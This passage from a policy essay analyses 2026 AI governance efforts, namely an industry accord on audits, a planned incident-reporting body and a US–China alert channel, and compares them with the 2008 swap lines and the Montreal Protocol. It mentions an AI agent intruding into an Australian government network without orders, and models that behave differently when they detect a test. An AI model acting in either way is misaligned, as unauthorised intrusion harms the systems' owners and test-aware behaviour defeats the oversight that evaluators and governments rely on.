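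The companies are also preparing their own rules. Since July, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting to create a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would define how companies report incidents. They hope to launch it by early 2027. Görgen objects that OpenAI left the Australian intrusion off a list of incidents it published alongside its own reporting rules. OpenAI may have had reasons for the omission, but the case is a good argument for letting someone else decide what a company must report.

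An agreement to slow down would demand much more of companies than an agreement to hire auditors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote shortly before the accord that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) replies that the companies released stronger models after agreeing to pace themselves, and that people should ignore what they say about risk. The companies may still have slowed down, since a model released after the agreement could have finished training months earlier or come out later than it otherwise would have. But the releases are what Olson would expect, because each company gains customers by releasing a model while its rivals wait, even though the companies are few enough to notice one another's conduct. American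 antitrust law also makes it risky for competitors to agree on delays among themselves, so they would probably need the government's help.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The accord cannot restrain Chinese companies, so a separate agreement between the U.S. and Chinese governments is important. After a summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would lead to its use or what each side would have to tell the other.

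The two governments' accounts differed even on what to call the technology. The White House reported that both sides would use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI throughout. This difference does no harm by itself, but negotiators who want to define an incident will have to agree on much harder wording.

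By 12 November the United States and China were still developing the direct alert channel and planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

A hotline can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which could be valuable if an AI agent broke into a foreign government's network without orders. Both governments want to avoid such a mistake, and a hotline does not oblige either to change course, so neither has much reason to block it. But a government can warn the other only about accidents it knows about. The United States could not have warned China about an intrusion that OpenAI had failed to notice, and a company that took weeks to tell Australia might be no quicker to tell Washington.

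### What public pressure has changed

The agreements followed weeks of calls for stricter rules from prominent people in politics and technology, and a series of embarrassing intrusions. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, which suggests that the companies were responding partly to public opinion. The timing is only circumstantial evidence of this, because investors, government customers and the companies' own staff also had reason to be alarmed.

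Public pressure has so far led to audits and talks, but no limit on what companies may build. American shoppers in the 1970s affected CFC makers more directly because they could buy deodorant made without CFCs. People can switch AI models, but this mostly moves business between companies that are all trying to build stronger models. They probably have more power as voters. According to Open Magazine, the White House was considering whether to make the accord's commitments binding.

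### How 2026 differs from 2008 and Montreal

The agreements of 2026 involve as few participants as the swap lines or the ozone treaty, but they require less of those participants and provide fewer ways to enforce compliance.

| | Swap lines, 2008 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | White House accord, 2026 | US–China channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | The Federal Reserve and 14 foreign central banks | Governments, with a few chemical companies closely involved | Six American companies and the administration | Two governments |
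| What they must do | Return the dollars on a fixed date | Halve CFC production and use | Hire auditors and set their own standards | Talk, and report incidents they have yet to define |
| What a defector would lose | The currency it had handed over, and probably future help | Trade in CFCs with members | Reputation | The other side's trust |
| Who can check | Both central banks | Anyone who measures the air | An auditor that the company hires | Each government, if it learns of the incident |

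No single company or government controls AI the way one committee controlled the resource everyone needed in 2008. Six companies could do a great deal together, but a rival outside their accord can gain from any restraint they show. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders and took effect only once countries accounting for most of the world's CFC consumption had joined. The companies' accord has no equivalent of either rule.

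Business interests also helped more in the earlier cases. Banks wanted the dollars, and DuPont expected to profit from selling replacements for CFCs. An AI company can profit from a reputation for safety, and strict rules might benefit a large company that can afford compliance more easily than its smaller rivals. But if a company held back its best model, it would have no substitute product to make up for the lost sales.

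An AI treaty would also be harder to monitor than the ozone treaty. Every tonne of a given CFC is the same, and the gas stays in the air for decades, where scientists can measure it. A model's abilities, by contrast, can change with new tools, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. Governments could use the findings of the ozone treaty's expert panels to tighten its limits. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but there is no treaty with limits that governments could tighten in response to its findings.

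The closest precedent may be the Vienna Convention of 1985, which set no limits on CFCs. Binding limits followed two and a half years later, after scientists reported the ozone hole and DuPont concluded that strict American rules were coming whether or not it cooperated. The six AI companies have less reason to expect such rules while the commitments remain voluntary.
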